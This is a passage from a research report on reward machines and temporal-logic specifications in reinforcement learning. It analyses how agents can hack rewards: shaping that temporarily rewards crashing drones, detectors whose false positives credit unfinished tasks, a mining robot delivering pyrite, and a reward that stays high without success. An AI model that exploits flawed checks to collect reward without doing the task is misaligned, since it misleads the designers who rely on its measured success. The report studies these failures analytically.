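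They used this potential to train a policy that flies two simulated drones to target positions. An episode ends if a drone leaves the permitted airspace or the drones collide. Early in training, the policy learned to crash the drones into the boundary and did worse than a policy trained without shaping. The crashes stopped once the agent's value estimates took the potential into account, but the policy needed about 10 million steps to catch up with the unshaped one. Cloete and colleagues' own potential also measures how close each drone is to its target. It can produce the same spike in principle, but in their tests the guidance towards the target outweighed it.

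Changing the sign of the potential moves the problem to the end of the task. Suppose the potential in the flag task is 0 at the start and 1 after one flag. Touching the yellow flag then earns nothing, and the first flag earns 0.9. But the last step of a successful episode earns 0 − 1 = −1, which cancels the reward of 1 for completing the task, so an untrained agent that already has one flag sees no benefit in finishing. The potential still adds the same discounted total to every policy, this time 0.

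The theorem permits this temporary form of reward hacking because it covers only which policies are best, not which ones an agent tries during training. If training stops early, or if the agent rarely explores alternatives after learning to crash, the designer may still end up with the bad policy.

### Rewards for whole formulas

The flag task ends after at most 25 steps. LTL can also describe tasks that never end, such as G F office, which means that the robot must keep returning to the office forever. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed an early way to turn any LTL formula into rewards. They translated the formula into a Rabin automaton, which lists states that a successful run must visit infinitely often and states that it may visit only finitely often. The agent receives a reward in the first kind of state and a penalty in the second, and it learns through ordinary reinforcement learning.

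Rewards of this kind can rank policies wrongly, as Hahn and colleagues showed with a counterexample in 2019. A calculation with G F office shows one way this can happen. There are no states to avoid, so the robot earns 1 for each moment in the office. Suppose it can take either a safe route that brings it to the office at every tenth step, forever, or a risky door. The door lets it stay in the office forever with probability one half, and otherwise locks it out for good. The safe route is certain to satisfy the formula, while the door satisfies it only half the time.

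With γ = 0.9, the safe route has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), about 1.54, and the door route has a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 10.5 and 50. Raising γ corrected the simplest flag reward, but here it makes the mistake slightly worse. The reward counts visits, while satisfying the formula depends only on whether the visits ever stop. The patrolling robot in the first section, which risked disabling itself to shorten its rounds, faced the same kind of trade-off.

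Cloete and colleagues mention one remedy, eventual discounting, which applies the discount only at visits to the accepting states, so the time between visits no longer matters. At γ = 0.9 the safe route has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 and the door has a return of 5, so the safe route correctly ranks higher.

The remedy can still favor the wrong route, because a run that makes many visits and then stops earns nearly full reward. Suppose one route always allows exactly 50 visits before a door jams forever, so it never satisfies the formula. Another satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches the office. At γ = 0.9, the first route has a return of about 9.95 and the second has 9. The second has the higher return only if γ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.1, which requires γ to exceed about 0.955. If the door jammed after 5,000 visits, γ would have to be much closer to 1.

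Each of these environments has a suitable setting, but choosing it requires knowing something about the environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes the same limitation in published methods. Two groups, one of them Hahn and colleagues, had proved that some setting of their methods produces the best policy for the formula, but that setting depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know.

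### What a finite number of samples can guarantee

Yang and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the problem. They consider an algorithm that samples transitions from an unknown environment and then outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples must be bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same bound must hold in every environment. They showed that such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula's truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps.

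Very few of the formulas in this field meet that condition. "Coffee now and at the next step" meets it, but "eventually coffee" doesn't, because however long the robot has gone without coffee, it might still get some. "Never break a decoration" doesn't either, because the robot might break one later. The coffee formula F(coffee ∧ F office) also fails the condition unless the designer adds a deadline.

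Two environments illustrate the reason. In both, an agent starts in state g, must eventually reach state h, and has two actions, left and right. In the first environment, the left action leads to h with a small probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g, while the right action leads to a trap with the same probability. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can reach h with certainty by repeating the correct action.

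Until the agent sees an exit from g, its data look the same in both environments. Any policy's chances of reaching h in the two environments add up to 1, because an action that leads to h in one leads to the trap in the other. A policy can't be nearly optimal in both, so without having seen an exit, any algorithm fails at least half the time in at least one of them. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the algorithm therefore needs

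½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means 161 samples when p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to all other formulas that can't be decided within a fixed number of steps. For each of these formulas, some pattern of events would satisfy or violate it if repeated forever, but a later event can always reverse that result. They build a similar pair of environments around that pattern.

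A deadline removes the difficulty because rare transitions then have little effect on the chance of success. If the agent must reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with probability at most 0.0001, so choosing the wrong action lowers the probability of success by at most 0.0001.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the pair of environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned the task quickly with p = 0.1, but the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. These algorithms can therefore work in practice, but the theorem means that someone who has trained an agent for a given number of steps cannot infer from this alone that the policy is good. Knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities would restore the guarantee, and an engineer might be able to supply one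 for a robot in a familiar building.

The theorem does not apply to reward machines with discounting. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that an agent can learn these to any desired accuracy with a number of samples that does not depend on the transition probabilities. Discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible, so the task effectively has a finite length. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, for example, all rewards after step 66 together add less than 0.01 to the return.

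The simplest flag reward is discounted, and at γ = 0.9 its best policy leaves the task half done. For most formulas, a designer must choose between an objective that an agent can learn with a guarantee and one that matches the formula exactly. Setting a deadline seems to me the compromise that gives up the least, since most real tasks have one and the formula then includes it explicitly.

### How well against how often

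A formula is either true or false of an episode, which gives a learning agent little guidance. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) instead uses the degree to which an episode satisfies the formula directly as the reward. For a condition such as "the distance to the goal is below 1 metre", the degree is 1 minus the distance. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest degree over the episode, and "eventually" takes the largest. The episode satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

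Li and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, and their method has an advantage when nothing is random. Each policy then produces one fixed episode, so if any policy satisfies the formula with a positive degree, the policy with the highest degree satisfies it too.

This link can fail when outcomes are random, because the agent then maximises the average degree. Suppose a robot must at some point come within 1 metre of a goal. A careful policy always gets to 0.9 metres, so its degree is always 0.1. A bolder policy reaches the goal exactly in half of its episodes, for a degree of 1, and gets no closer than 1.5 metres in the others, for a degree of −0.5. Its average degree is 0.25, so the robot learns the bolder policy, which fails half the time, although the careful one never fails. Cloete and colleagues object more generally that maximising the expected degree is not equivalent to maximising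 the probability of satisfaction.

Li and colleagues compared their policies with ones trained on hand-made rewards, and judged both by the degree of satisfaction. Their own agents were trained to maximise that same quantity, so the comparison can't reveal the problem, but counting successful episodes would.

Cloete and colleagues use a similar measure of closeness, but only inside a potential function. A poor measure can therefore slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. For picking up an object, the distance between the gripper and the object is good enough, even though the gripper can be very close to the object without holding it. If the same distance were used directly as the reward, the robot would earn reward for hovering near the object.

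### Rewards that never disagree

Adding potential-based shaping terms to a reward leaves its ranking of all policies unchanged. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues in the first section, ranking all policies identically is almost the only way for two rewards to be unhackable.

In the flag task, a pair of rewards that looks harmless fails this test. One pays 1 for completing the task, and the other, the repaired reward, pays 1 for the first flag and 101 for the second. They never rank any two of the three policies in opposite orders, since both put finishing first and the completion reward treats the other two as equal. The pair is still hackable, because the rewards disagree about a fourth policy, which tosses a weighted coin at the start, finishes the task with probability 0.02 and otherwise walks into the yellow flag. The completion reward ranks this policy above the blue-only policy,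 with a return of about 0.003 against 0, while the repaired reward ranks it below, with about 0.28 against 0.39.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds for policies that have no such coin and choose each action from the current state alone, as long as they can give every action any probability. Excluding bad policies, such as the one with the coin, doesn't avoid the result. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed amount of the best, however small, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

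Some hackable staged rewards are more dangerous than others. The reversal above involves policies that hardly ever complete the task. The original progress reward has a much worse defect, because the policy that maximizes it never completes the task. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals that lose more than some amount of true return, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Either version would be more useful for comparing staged rewards with outcome rewards, but it would require information about the environment and the training method that the present theorem does not require.

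### What the proofs take for granted

All of these results take as given a formula, or a reward and a labelling function, and none of them shows that these describe what the designer wanted. A formula can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. For example, the flag formula requires "not yellow until blue" once the robot has the orange flag. That condition lapses as soon as the robot collects the blue flag, so a robot that touched the yellow flag at the same moment would still complete the task. This can't happen on this grid because the flags are on different squares. On a map where two flags could share a square, the robot could break the intended order and still earn full reward, and every proof about that reward would still hold.

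Cloete and colleagues say that descriptions of a task in ordinary language leave many constraints and special cases unstated, and that these often get lost when someone writes the formula. Like most researchers in this area, they also assume that the labelling function is always correct. If it is wrong, what counts as completing the task changes, whereas an error in their measure of closeness only makes the guidance worse.

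Even a small detector error rate can let a robot satisfy a formula without doing the task. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "office" at 1% of steps, independently of what the robot does. A robot that stands still for 300 steps then satisfies F office with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 95%. If the "coffee" detector has the same fault and there is no deadline, every policy satisfies the whole coffee formula with probability 1, because false reports eventually complete it. A method that provably maximises this probability may therefore return a policy that never moves instead of one that delivers the coffee.

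## Experiments with hand-written stage specifications

Most experiments with reward machines and LTL run in simulators, where the labelling function can read the exact position of every object. Event detection is therefore perfect, so any failure must come from the specification or the learning. Fewer studies add detection errors, which is closer to what a real robot would face.

### Learning all stages from each step

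Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return an agent can get by taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way towards

r + γ max q(s′, a′),

which is the reward r that the agent just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced Q-learning for reward machines together with the reward machine. The algorithm keeps a separate set of estimates for each stage. After every step, it looks up the reward and next stage that the observed events would have produced in each stage, and updates that stage's estimates.

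Suppose the coffee robot has no coffee and walks from (4,5) down to the office at (4,4). This step earns nothing in the robot's actual stage, but it would have completed the task and earned 1 in the stage "Has coffee". If each update moves an estimate halfway to its new value, the "Has coffee" estimate for going down from (4,5) rises from 0 to 0.5. If the robot later walks from (4,6) to (4,5), still without coffee, the "Has coffee" estimate for that step rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The robot can therefore learn the way to the office before it ever picks up coffee.

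This works because the robot moves the same way with and without coffee. If the office door opened only for a robot holding a cup, and the state recorded only the robot's position, the software could not reliably use a step through the door in one stage to predict what would happen in the other.

In the early experiments on small grids and continuous control problems, agents that used the machine's structure learned in fewer steps and ended up with better policies. A successor, counterfactual experiences for reward machines, applies the same idea to other learning algorithms. Neither method changes the reward, so both should also help an agent find a loophole sooner. They would also spread a detector error across stages. If the labelling function wrongly outputs "office" in a corridor, the robot learns that the corridor gives a reward in the stage "Has coffee", even if the robot has no coffee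 at the time.

### Robot arms, drones and forbidden areas

Cloete and colleagues tested PlatoLTL in four simulated environments. In the hardest one, a robot arm has to pick up and place coloured cubes. A formula can require the arm to hold a certain cube and to have its gripper at a certain position and angle. A single policy trains on many formulas and then has to carry out new ones. The researchers trained each version ten times from different random starting points and tested it over 512 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

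Potential-based shaping raised the arm's success rate from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%, depending on the formula. Without shaping, the agent earns no reward until the right cube is in the right place at the right angle, which almost never happens through random movement. A pair of drones reached success rates between 84.4% and 96.2% with shaping, while the unshaped version was still far from finished learning. Shaping made little or no difference for a four-legged robot that walks between coloured zones, or in a grid world, where agents found the subgoals without help.

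The shaping for the arm had to include a stage that is not in the formula. "Hold the cube and have the gripper at the target" requires both conditions at the same moment but doesn't order them. A simple measure of closeness uses the larger of two distances, from gripper to cube and from gripper to target. If the cube lies 40 centimetres from the target, the gripper scores best halfway between them, at 20 centimetres from each. Grasping the cube where it lies scores worse, because the target is still 40 centimetres away. Cloete and colleagues therefore label some conditions, such as holding an object, as persistent, and guide the arm to satisfy those first. A mistake in these labels would only slow learning, as would a poor measure of closeness.

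*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) puts more weight on what the agent must avoid. For each stage, the method uses a formula's automaton to extract the subgoals that lead forward and the conditions that would make success impossible. The agent learns to estimate both its future reward and the smallest safety margin it will have from now on. It then takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose predicted margin stays above zero. It also learns from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay, which treats the place the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

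They compared this with two earlier methods. One, a shaped reward machine, used counterfactual experiences and ended the episode when the agent did something forbidden. The other, the Logical Options Framework, trained a separate policy for each subgoal and gave a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step. The agents were a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". Each trained for 5 million steps in five runs, and each policy was tested for 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. The table shows the range of average success rates across the three agents.

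| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Shaped reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 83.8–100% | 91.2–98.8% | 0–1.2% |
| Two goals in any order | 92.5–98.8% | 76.2–100% | 0–61.3% |
| One goal, one forbidden area | 85–100% | 0–15% | 2.5–3.8% |
| Area forbidden until the first goal, then a second goal | 60–97.5% | 0% | 0–2.5% |
| Endless loop, one forbidden area | 62.5–82.5% | 0% | 0% |

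Even with a correct list of stages, the shaped reward machine stayed below 4% success in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was the point mass with two goals in any order, where it reached 61.3%. Manganaris and colleagues attribute the failures to late rewards and the difficulty of reaching subgoals reliably without their goal-based training. A test of their own method supports this explanation. When they removed hindsight experience replay, its average success over all tasks except the endless loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

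Most of these failures are not reward hacking, since the failing agents also earned almost no reward. But in one case, on the task with two goals in order, the point mass with the shaped reward machine earned an average reward of 91 and never succeeded. The reward counts the steps the agent spends near the final goal, while success means the whole episode satisfied the formula. With the Logical Options Framework, the same agent earned only 11 and succeeded in 98.8% of episodes.

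High reward without success is a sign of reward hacking, since difficulty in reaching subgoals would explain a low reward but not a high one. The agent may have exploited a difference between the automaton and the formula, or the two scores may define "near the goal" differently. Someone would have to watch the episodes to find out which, because the averages are consistent with both explanations.

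### What a success rate leaves out

Both studies measure success by whether the agent satisfies the formula, using the same kinds of events that determined progress during training. This is a sensible way to measure whether and how quickly an agent learns to satisfy a formula, but it can't reveal a hacked specification, because an agent that satisfies a bad formula counts as a success.

If the event "holding the cube" became true whenever the closed gripper was within two centimetres of a cube, an arm that closed its gripper beside the cube would earn its reward in training and then pass the test. The reported success rate could be 97% with every cube still on the table. There is no sign that this happened in Cloete and colleagues' experiments, but their success rates would look the same if it had.

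For endless tasks, the experiments also score agents on something easier to measure than whether they satisfy the formula. Cloete and colleagues count how often the agent visits accepting states within the time limit. Manganaris and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent stays safe and completes at least one loop. An agent that completes one loop and then stays somewhere safe would pass, although the formula requires it to keep looping forever.

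Manganaris and colleagues keep the success score separate from the reward, which revealed the odd result. But both scores rely on the same simulated positions, so a wrong definition of an event would affect both. They also ran a policy on a real robot arm in a storage cabinet. The policy based its actions on the state of a simulation that matched the cabinet's geometry, so the trial showed that the arm could carry out the movements but did not test an event detector.

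### A detector that is wrong 1% of the time

Random false positives on 1% of steps can cause an unfinished task to be marked complete, as in the earlier example of a robot standing still. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one false stage completion is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Ordered stages give some protection against false positives. If every stage's detector has the same fault, a robot that never moves completes a two-stage task by accident in about 60% of 200-step episodes, because it needs two false positives in the right order. It completes a five-stage task in about 5%. If only the final event were rewarded, the robot would need just one false positive, however long the task is. Rewarding each completed stage loses part of this protection, since the robot collects the first reward in 87% of episodes.

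These figures assume that errors are equally likely everywhere, but real detectors usually fail in particular conditions, such as poor light or an unusual viewing angle. On the office grid of 108 squares, a detector might be wrong 20% of the time on five squares and never on the others. A test in which the robot wandered evenly over the floor would still measure an average false-positive rate of about 1%. But a robot that stays on one of the five squares has an 89% chance of a false completion within ten steps. If the detectors for all five stages fail on the same square, the robot has about a 98% chance of being credited with the whole task within 50 steps.

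Training can lead the agent to such a square. A few false positives there earn it reward, so it returns more often and collects more of them. The error rate that matters is the one under the trained policy, which can be much higher than the rate under random behaviour. An agent that optimises its reward may therefore do worse than one that acts at random.

### Keeping a belief about the stage

An agent with an unreliable detector can keep a probability for each stage instead of committing to one. Parac and colleagues work through an example in the office, where two of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor responds to 99% of real events and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other squares.

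The agent first converts the sensor's output into a probability that the robot is at a coffee machine. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the robot would be at a coffee machine 200 times. The sensor is 99% accurate, so it would detect 198 of those and give 106 false alarms during the other 10,600 visits. Of the 304 alarms, 198 would be real, so an alarm is correct only about 65% of the time.

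Next, the agent updates its belief. For each possible current stage, it multiplies the probability of being in that stage by the probability of the events that would lead to each next stage. It then adds up the results for each next stage:

new belief in u′ = Σ (belief in u) × P(events that lead from u to u′),

where the sum runs over all stages u. At the start, the robot is almost certain that it has no coffee. After one alarm, the belief is about 0.65 for "Has coffee" and 0.35 for "No coffee yet". The policy receives these numbers as input, so it can learn to go back for coffee when it is unsure.

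The calculation assumes that each reading is new evidence. If the robot stays on the same square, its belief in "Has coffee" rises to 0.88 after a second alarm and 0.96 after a third. But if a fixed cause triggers the alarm, such as a red bin that looks like a coffee machine, the repeat readings add no information and the belief should stay at 0.65. The 0.65 also depends on the robot visiting all squares about equally, which a trained robot will not do.

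### The robot that kept digging

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, studied this problem with a mining robot. The robot has to dig up gold on a small grid and take it to a depot, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the depot. It can't tell whether it has found gold, but it has an estimate of how likely each square is to contain gold. Each move reduces the reward by 0.05, so digging everywhere is not worthwhile.

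The experiments compared several ways of using the estimates at different levels of error. When the estimates were perfect, all of the methods did nearly as well as possible. Thresholding, which treats anything above 50% as true, tolerated small errors but failed when an error pushed a square's estimate over the threshold. A stage belief that treated every dig as independent did poorly overall because the robot usually dug in the same square repeatedly. A version that updated the belief only once per square was much more robust.

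In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test and added harder ones. In the new grid, the four squares on the right contain gold, and two nearer squares contain worthless iron pyrite. If a square has an estimated 30% chance of gold, the agent's belief that it has found gold there should stay at 0.3 however many times it digs. If the agent treats the digs as independent, its belief after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. With thresholding, the agent typically dug in a pyrite square that had an estimated 60% chance of gold, then went straight to the depot.

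Two tasks with a limited view produced similar mistakes. In one, a car had to collect a package and return home without running a red light, but its camera faced only forwards. With thresholding, the car often crossed the junction in reverse. It could not see the light while reversing, and because red was the less likely colour, its estimated stage never recorded a violation.

In the other, a robot has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done. Each has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't check from outside. The robot with the independent belief often wandered outside without ever going in. After ten steps, its belief that a given chore had been done was 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%, which gives about 95% for all three. The true chance was 1 in 27, or about 4%.

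The first robot was not reward hacking in this report's sense, although the 2022 paper describes it as exploiting errors. In both studies by Li and colleagues, training used the true reward, so repeated digging brought no extra reward. In the gold task, the agent estimated its future return as an average over stages, weighted by its stage belief. A stronger belief that it had gold therefore raised the estimate, whether or not it had any. The digging robot seems to have misjudged its situation rather than found a way to be rewarded for failure. If the reward had come from the same detector, however, the robot that delivered pyrite would have received the full reward.

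Training on the true reward can also teach an agent to avoid situations where its detector is unreliable. In a third task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and the detector was least reliable near the distance where a touch began to count. The agents could learn to drive closer, where the detector was more reliable, and all the methods with a stage estimate succeeded.

The most reliable method in 2024 used a neural network that estimated the stage from the whole history, so it could learn that digging ten times in one square is worth no more than digging once. It did about as well as an agent that knew the true events, but it needed training episodes that someone had labelled with the true stages. An agent with memory but no information about stages made little progress on any of the tasks, so even an uncertain stage estimate can help.

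These studies come closer to an independent check than studies with perfect detection. They score the agent on the events that actually occurred rather than the ones it detected, so the pyrite counts as a failure. But they use the same reward machine for training and scoring, so a missing stage or wrong order in that machine would go unnoticed.

### Prob-IRM and the October 2026 experiments

Parac and colleagues published the most detailed of these noise studies in October 2026. Their method, Prob-IRM, does not need the true events during training. It learns the reward machine by sampling possible event records from the sensor probabilities and searching for a simple machine that explains most of them. They used a hand-written machine as a comparison.

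The experiments used two environments with three tasks each. In the office grid, the tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver coffee and mail, and visit four places in order. The results are averages over five sets of ten random maps. In the other environment, the agent was a ball that had to touch moving balls of certain colours, mostly in a fixed order, with five runs for each task.

The main tests used three noise levels, given as sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where 0.8 means that a reported event is real with a probability of 80%. Coffee is rare on the grid, so even a few false alarms lower the confidence considerably. With two coffee machines on 108 squares, a sensor with equal error rates in both directions has a confidence of 0.8 when its false-alarm rate is about 0.5% per step. The noisiest setting was therefore milder than the 1% example above, but it would still give a 61%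 chance of a false alarm in 200 steps. In most tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy.

Prob-IRM competed against three alternatives:

- a correct hand-written machine with a stage belief
- an earlier method that learns a machine but trusts its sensors completely
- a neural network with memory and no reward machine

Prob-IRM consistently completed the coffee task and matched the hand-written machine, though it took longer because it first had to learn the stages. The method that treated sensor readings as correct did well without noise and much worse with it. The network with memory never solved the office tasks reliably. On the four-place task, Prob-IRM succeeded at confidences of 1.0 and 0.9 but did worse at 0.8, which the researchers attributed to one difficult run. It solved all three ball tasks at every noise level.

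At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well with sequences of up to three places, began to struggle with four and did much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free records of a completed task become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. So although adding stages makes accidental completion less likely, it also leaves the learner with fewer error-free records.

When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, small estimated probabilities of having reached a final stage added up over the episode. The software ends an episode once this total reaches 50%, so some episodes ended too early. The total grew more slowly with the learned machine. So a specification can describe the task correctly and still work poorly with particular sensors.

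Prob-IRM computes its reward from the stage belief. At each step, the agent receives the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus any increase in its belief that it has failed. Suppose a robot is certain that it has coffee, and its office sensor is 99% accurate. By the same calculation as before, with one office among 108 squares, a single alarm raises its belief in success by about 0.48, and the robot receives that reward whether the alarm is true or false.

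With discounting, making the delivery earns the robot more reward than waiting for false alarms, unless the office is far away. The robot would wait 100 steps on average for each false alarm, while walking into the office triggers the sensor almost at once. But if the office sensor always gave an alarm on some square near the coffee machine, the robot would have no reason to go further.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that repeated readings can inflate the belief, but report little effect in their experiments. They also list other limits. If the office can only be reached through the coffee room, the method learns a machine without the coffee stage, which would fail in a building with another entrance. In theory, the method could also switch between two machines forever. And it assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because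 a person checks, although the result is often the hardest thing to detect.

The score in these experiments is an episode's total reward, excluding shaping rewards. The definition doesn't specify whether this reward is based on the true events or on the agent's beliefs about them. If it is based on beliefs, an agent that fooled itself would also score well.

### Random noise and errors an agent can find

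The experiments with Prob-IRM mostly show that an agent can learn despite sensors that fail at random. This is useful, but reward hacking is a different problem. An agent can't cause random errors and can only get more of them by waiting. In the recorded cases of reward hacking, the error depended on something the agent controlled. The robot hand moved between the camera and the object, and the NetHack agent ate the mold. We can't infer much from an average over random errors about what happens once an agent can choose when the detector fails.

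Parac and colleagues came closer in an additional test, where they replaced the random sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 episodes of random behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations that the robot must not break. These classifiers make the same mistake every time they receive the same input, so an agent could learn where they fail. Both Prob-IRM and the hand-written machine learned worse policies than in the main tests. The learning curves don't show whether the agents sought out the classifiers' mistakes or the mistakes just made learning harder.

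The gold-mining grid has fixed errors that an agent can return to, but its experiments used the true reward. A direct test would reward the robot according to its detector and then count the gold at the depot, once with a reward for each stage and once with a reward only for delivery. With thresholding, I expect the robot to deliver pyrite in both versions, because both rely on the same judgement of what it dug up. Splitting the digging into smaller stages would not help. Adding a stage in which the robot weighs the ore probably would, since gold is nearly four times as dense as pyrite and a scale's errors differ from a camera's.

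## Stages in the wrong order or with the wrong timing

Even with perfect detectors, a specification can put the stages in the wrong order or give them the wrong time limits. Often such a mistake only hurts performance, because the agent is slow or because it fails and loses reward. In some cases, though, the mistake lets the agent earn reward without producing the result the designer wanted.

### An order that the task does not need

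Suppose a robot must deliver letters to three offices and can do so in any order. The reward machine has to track which offices have their letter, so it needs eight states. The designer can't merge any of them. For example, if the machine were in the same state after a delivery to office 1 as after deliveries to offices 1 and 2, a delivery to office 3 would have to complete the task in both cases or in neither. In general, n subtasks that can be done in any order need 2ⁿ states, which is 256 for eight subtasks and over a million for twenty.

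A fixed order needs only n + 1 states, and a person can check it by reading down a list, so designers may fix an order even when the task doesn't need one. Suppose the offices lie 2, 4 and 6 squares along a corridor. Delivering to the nearest first takes 6 steps. If the machine requires the farthest office first, then the nearest, then the middle one, the robot needs 12 steps and walks past two offices whose letters it is carrying. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the last delivery, its return falls from 0.59 to 0.31. The robot still delivers all the letters, so this is a loss of performance.

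A fixed order does more damage when the agent can't repeat a subtask. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid where a robot has to bring boxes to a station and automatically picks up a box when it enters the box's square. If the machine required box 1 first and the robot crossed box 2's square before then, it would pick up box 2 too early and could never repeat that pickup. The robot could then bring every box to the station and earn nothing, which is the reverse of reward hacking.

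Dropping an unnecessary order, however, makes accidental completion more likely. In the earlier example with a 1% false-positive rate, a motionless robot completed five ordered stages in about 5% of episodes. If the stages can come in any order, each detector needs only one false positive at any point in the episode, and the figure rises to about 49%.

Levina and colleagues let the designer write a short machine that only counts the remaining boxes, which software then expands. The simplest expansion has a separate branch for every order, or 40,320 branches for eight boxes. Their first improvement labels each state with the remaining subtasks and merges states with the same label. Their second, the coupled reward machine, splits each state where the agent has a choice into one state per remaining subtask and treats the agent as being in all of them at once.

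The agent can then learn one policy for each subtask, whichever other subtasks remain, so a task with eight boxes and a station needs nine policies. To choose the order, the software records the fewest steps the agent has needed to finish the task from each of the coupled states. In an example with two boxes, the fewest recorded steps are 12 when the robot starts with box 1 and 10 when it starts with box 2, so it fetches box 2 first.

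The experiments covered three kinds of task: bringing two to eight boxes to a station, taking coffee to two to six offices, and touching two to five moving balls of given colours. Each method had ten runs of up to a million steps. The coupled machines learned fastest on all three. Their running time grew in proportion to the number of subtasks, while methods using counterfactual experiences had running times that grew exponentially. The machines with a branch for every order ran out of memory with more than five boxes. Because detection was perfect and the score was the average reward per step, these results measure learning speed and give little evidence about reward hacking.

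Comparing orders by their record of fewest steps is also reliable only if the same actions always have the same results. Suppose one order takes 40 steps in 99 episodes out of 100 and 10 steps in the remaining one. Its record is 10, so the agent would prefer it to an order that always takes 12. Levina and colleagues plan to use the expected number of steps instead.

### Solving each stage by itself

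Even when the order is right, the best way to complete one stage may be a bad start to the next. Suppose an office floor has two coffee machines. The near one is 2 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, for a total of 14. The far one is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office, for a total of 9. The table shows the robot's return with γ = 0.9 under three reward schemes.

| Reward | Near machine | Far machine |
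|---|---|---|
| 1 for coffee, with a separate policy for this stage | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 1 for coffee and 1 for delivery, with one policy for both | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 1 for delivery only | 0.25 | 0.43 |

A policy trained only to get coffee sends the robot to the near machine, as in the case Toro Icarte and colleagues reported. A single policy trained for both stages can still send it there if each stage has its own reward, because discounting favours the earlier reward, as it did with the flags. The far machine then has the higher return only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.938. If only the delivery earns a reward, the robot chooses the far machine at any discount factor.

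In 2000, Thomas Dietterich distinguished two standards for policies made of several parts. A policy is recursively optimal if each part is the best for its own subtask, given the parts it uses, regardless of what comes afterwards. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy with the same division into subtasks has a higher return on the whole task. Going to the near machine is recursively optimal when getting coffee is its own subtask, while going to the far machine is hierarchically optimal when the reward is for delivery. Recursive optimality is useful in practice because a policy for getting coffee that ignores the rest of the task can be reused in other tasks.

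A hierarchically optimal policy still takes any extra steps that an unnecessary order requires. In the corridor, the shortest route that visits the farthest office first, then the nearest, then the middle one takes 12 steps.

The Q-learning algorithm of Toro Icarte and colleagues avoids the shortsighted choice because its updates carry value back from later stages to earlier ones. Arriving at the far machine is worth 0.73, the discounted value of a delivery four steps later, while arriving at the near one is worth 0.31. The researchers prove that the algorithm finds an optimal policy when it keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, and note that hierarchical methods may not find one.

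Levina and colleagues do train a separate policy for each subtask, so they need another remedy. When the agent completes a subtask, it receives a reward that depends on the length of the whole episode. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the episode was as short as the shortest so far, and γ^(k+1) if it was k steps longer. The route through the near coffee machine is 5 steps longer than the shortest route, so with γ = 0.9, getting coffee there earns 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The coffee policy's discounted reward is then 0.48 for the near machine and 0.66 for the far one, so the policy now chooses the far one.

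They tested this reward on the moving balls, where the agent may have to slow down before touching one ball so that it can turn towards the next. With a fixed reward of 1 for each ball, the agent settled on worse policies. They used the fixed reward in the two grid settings, reasoning that the subtasks do not affect each other. That may not hold in their office, which has more than one coffee machine, because the agent's choice of machine could affect the next subtask.

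### When the first choice can't be undone

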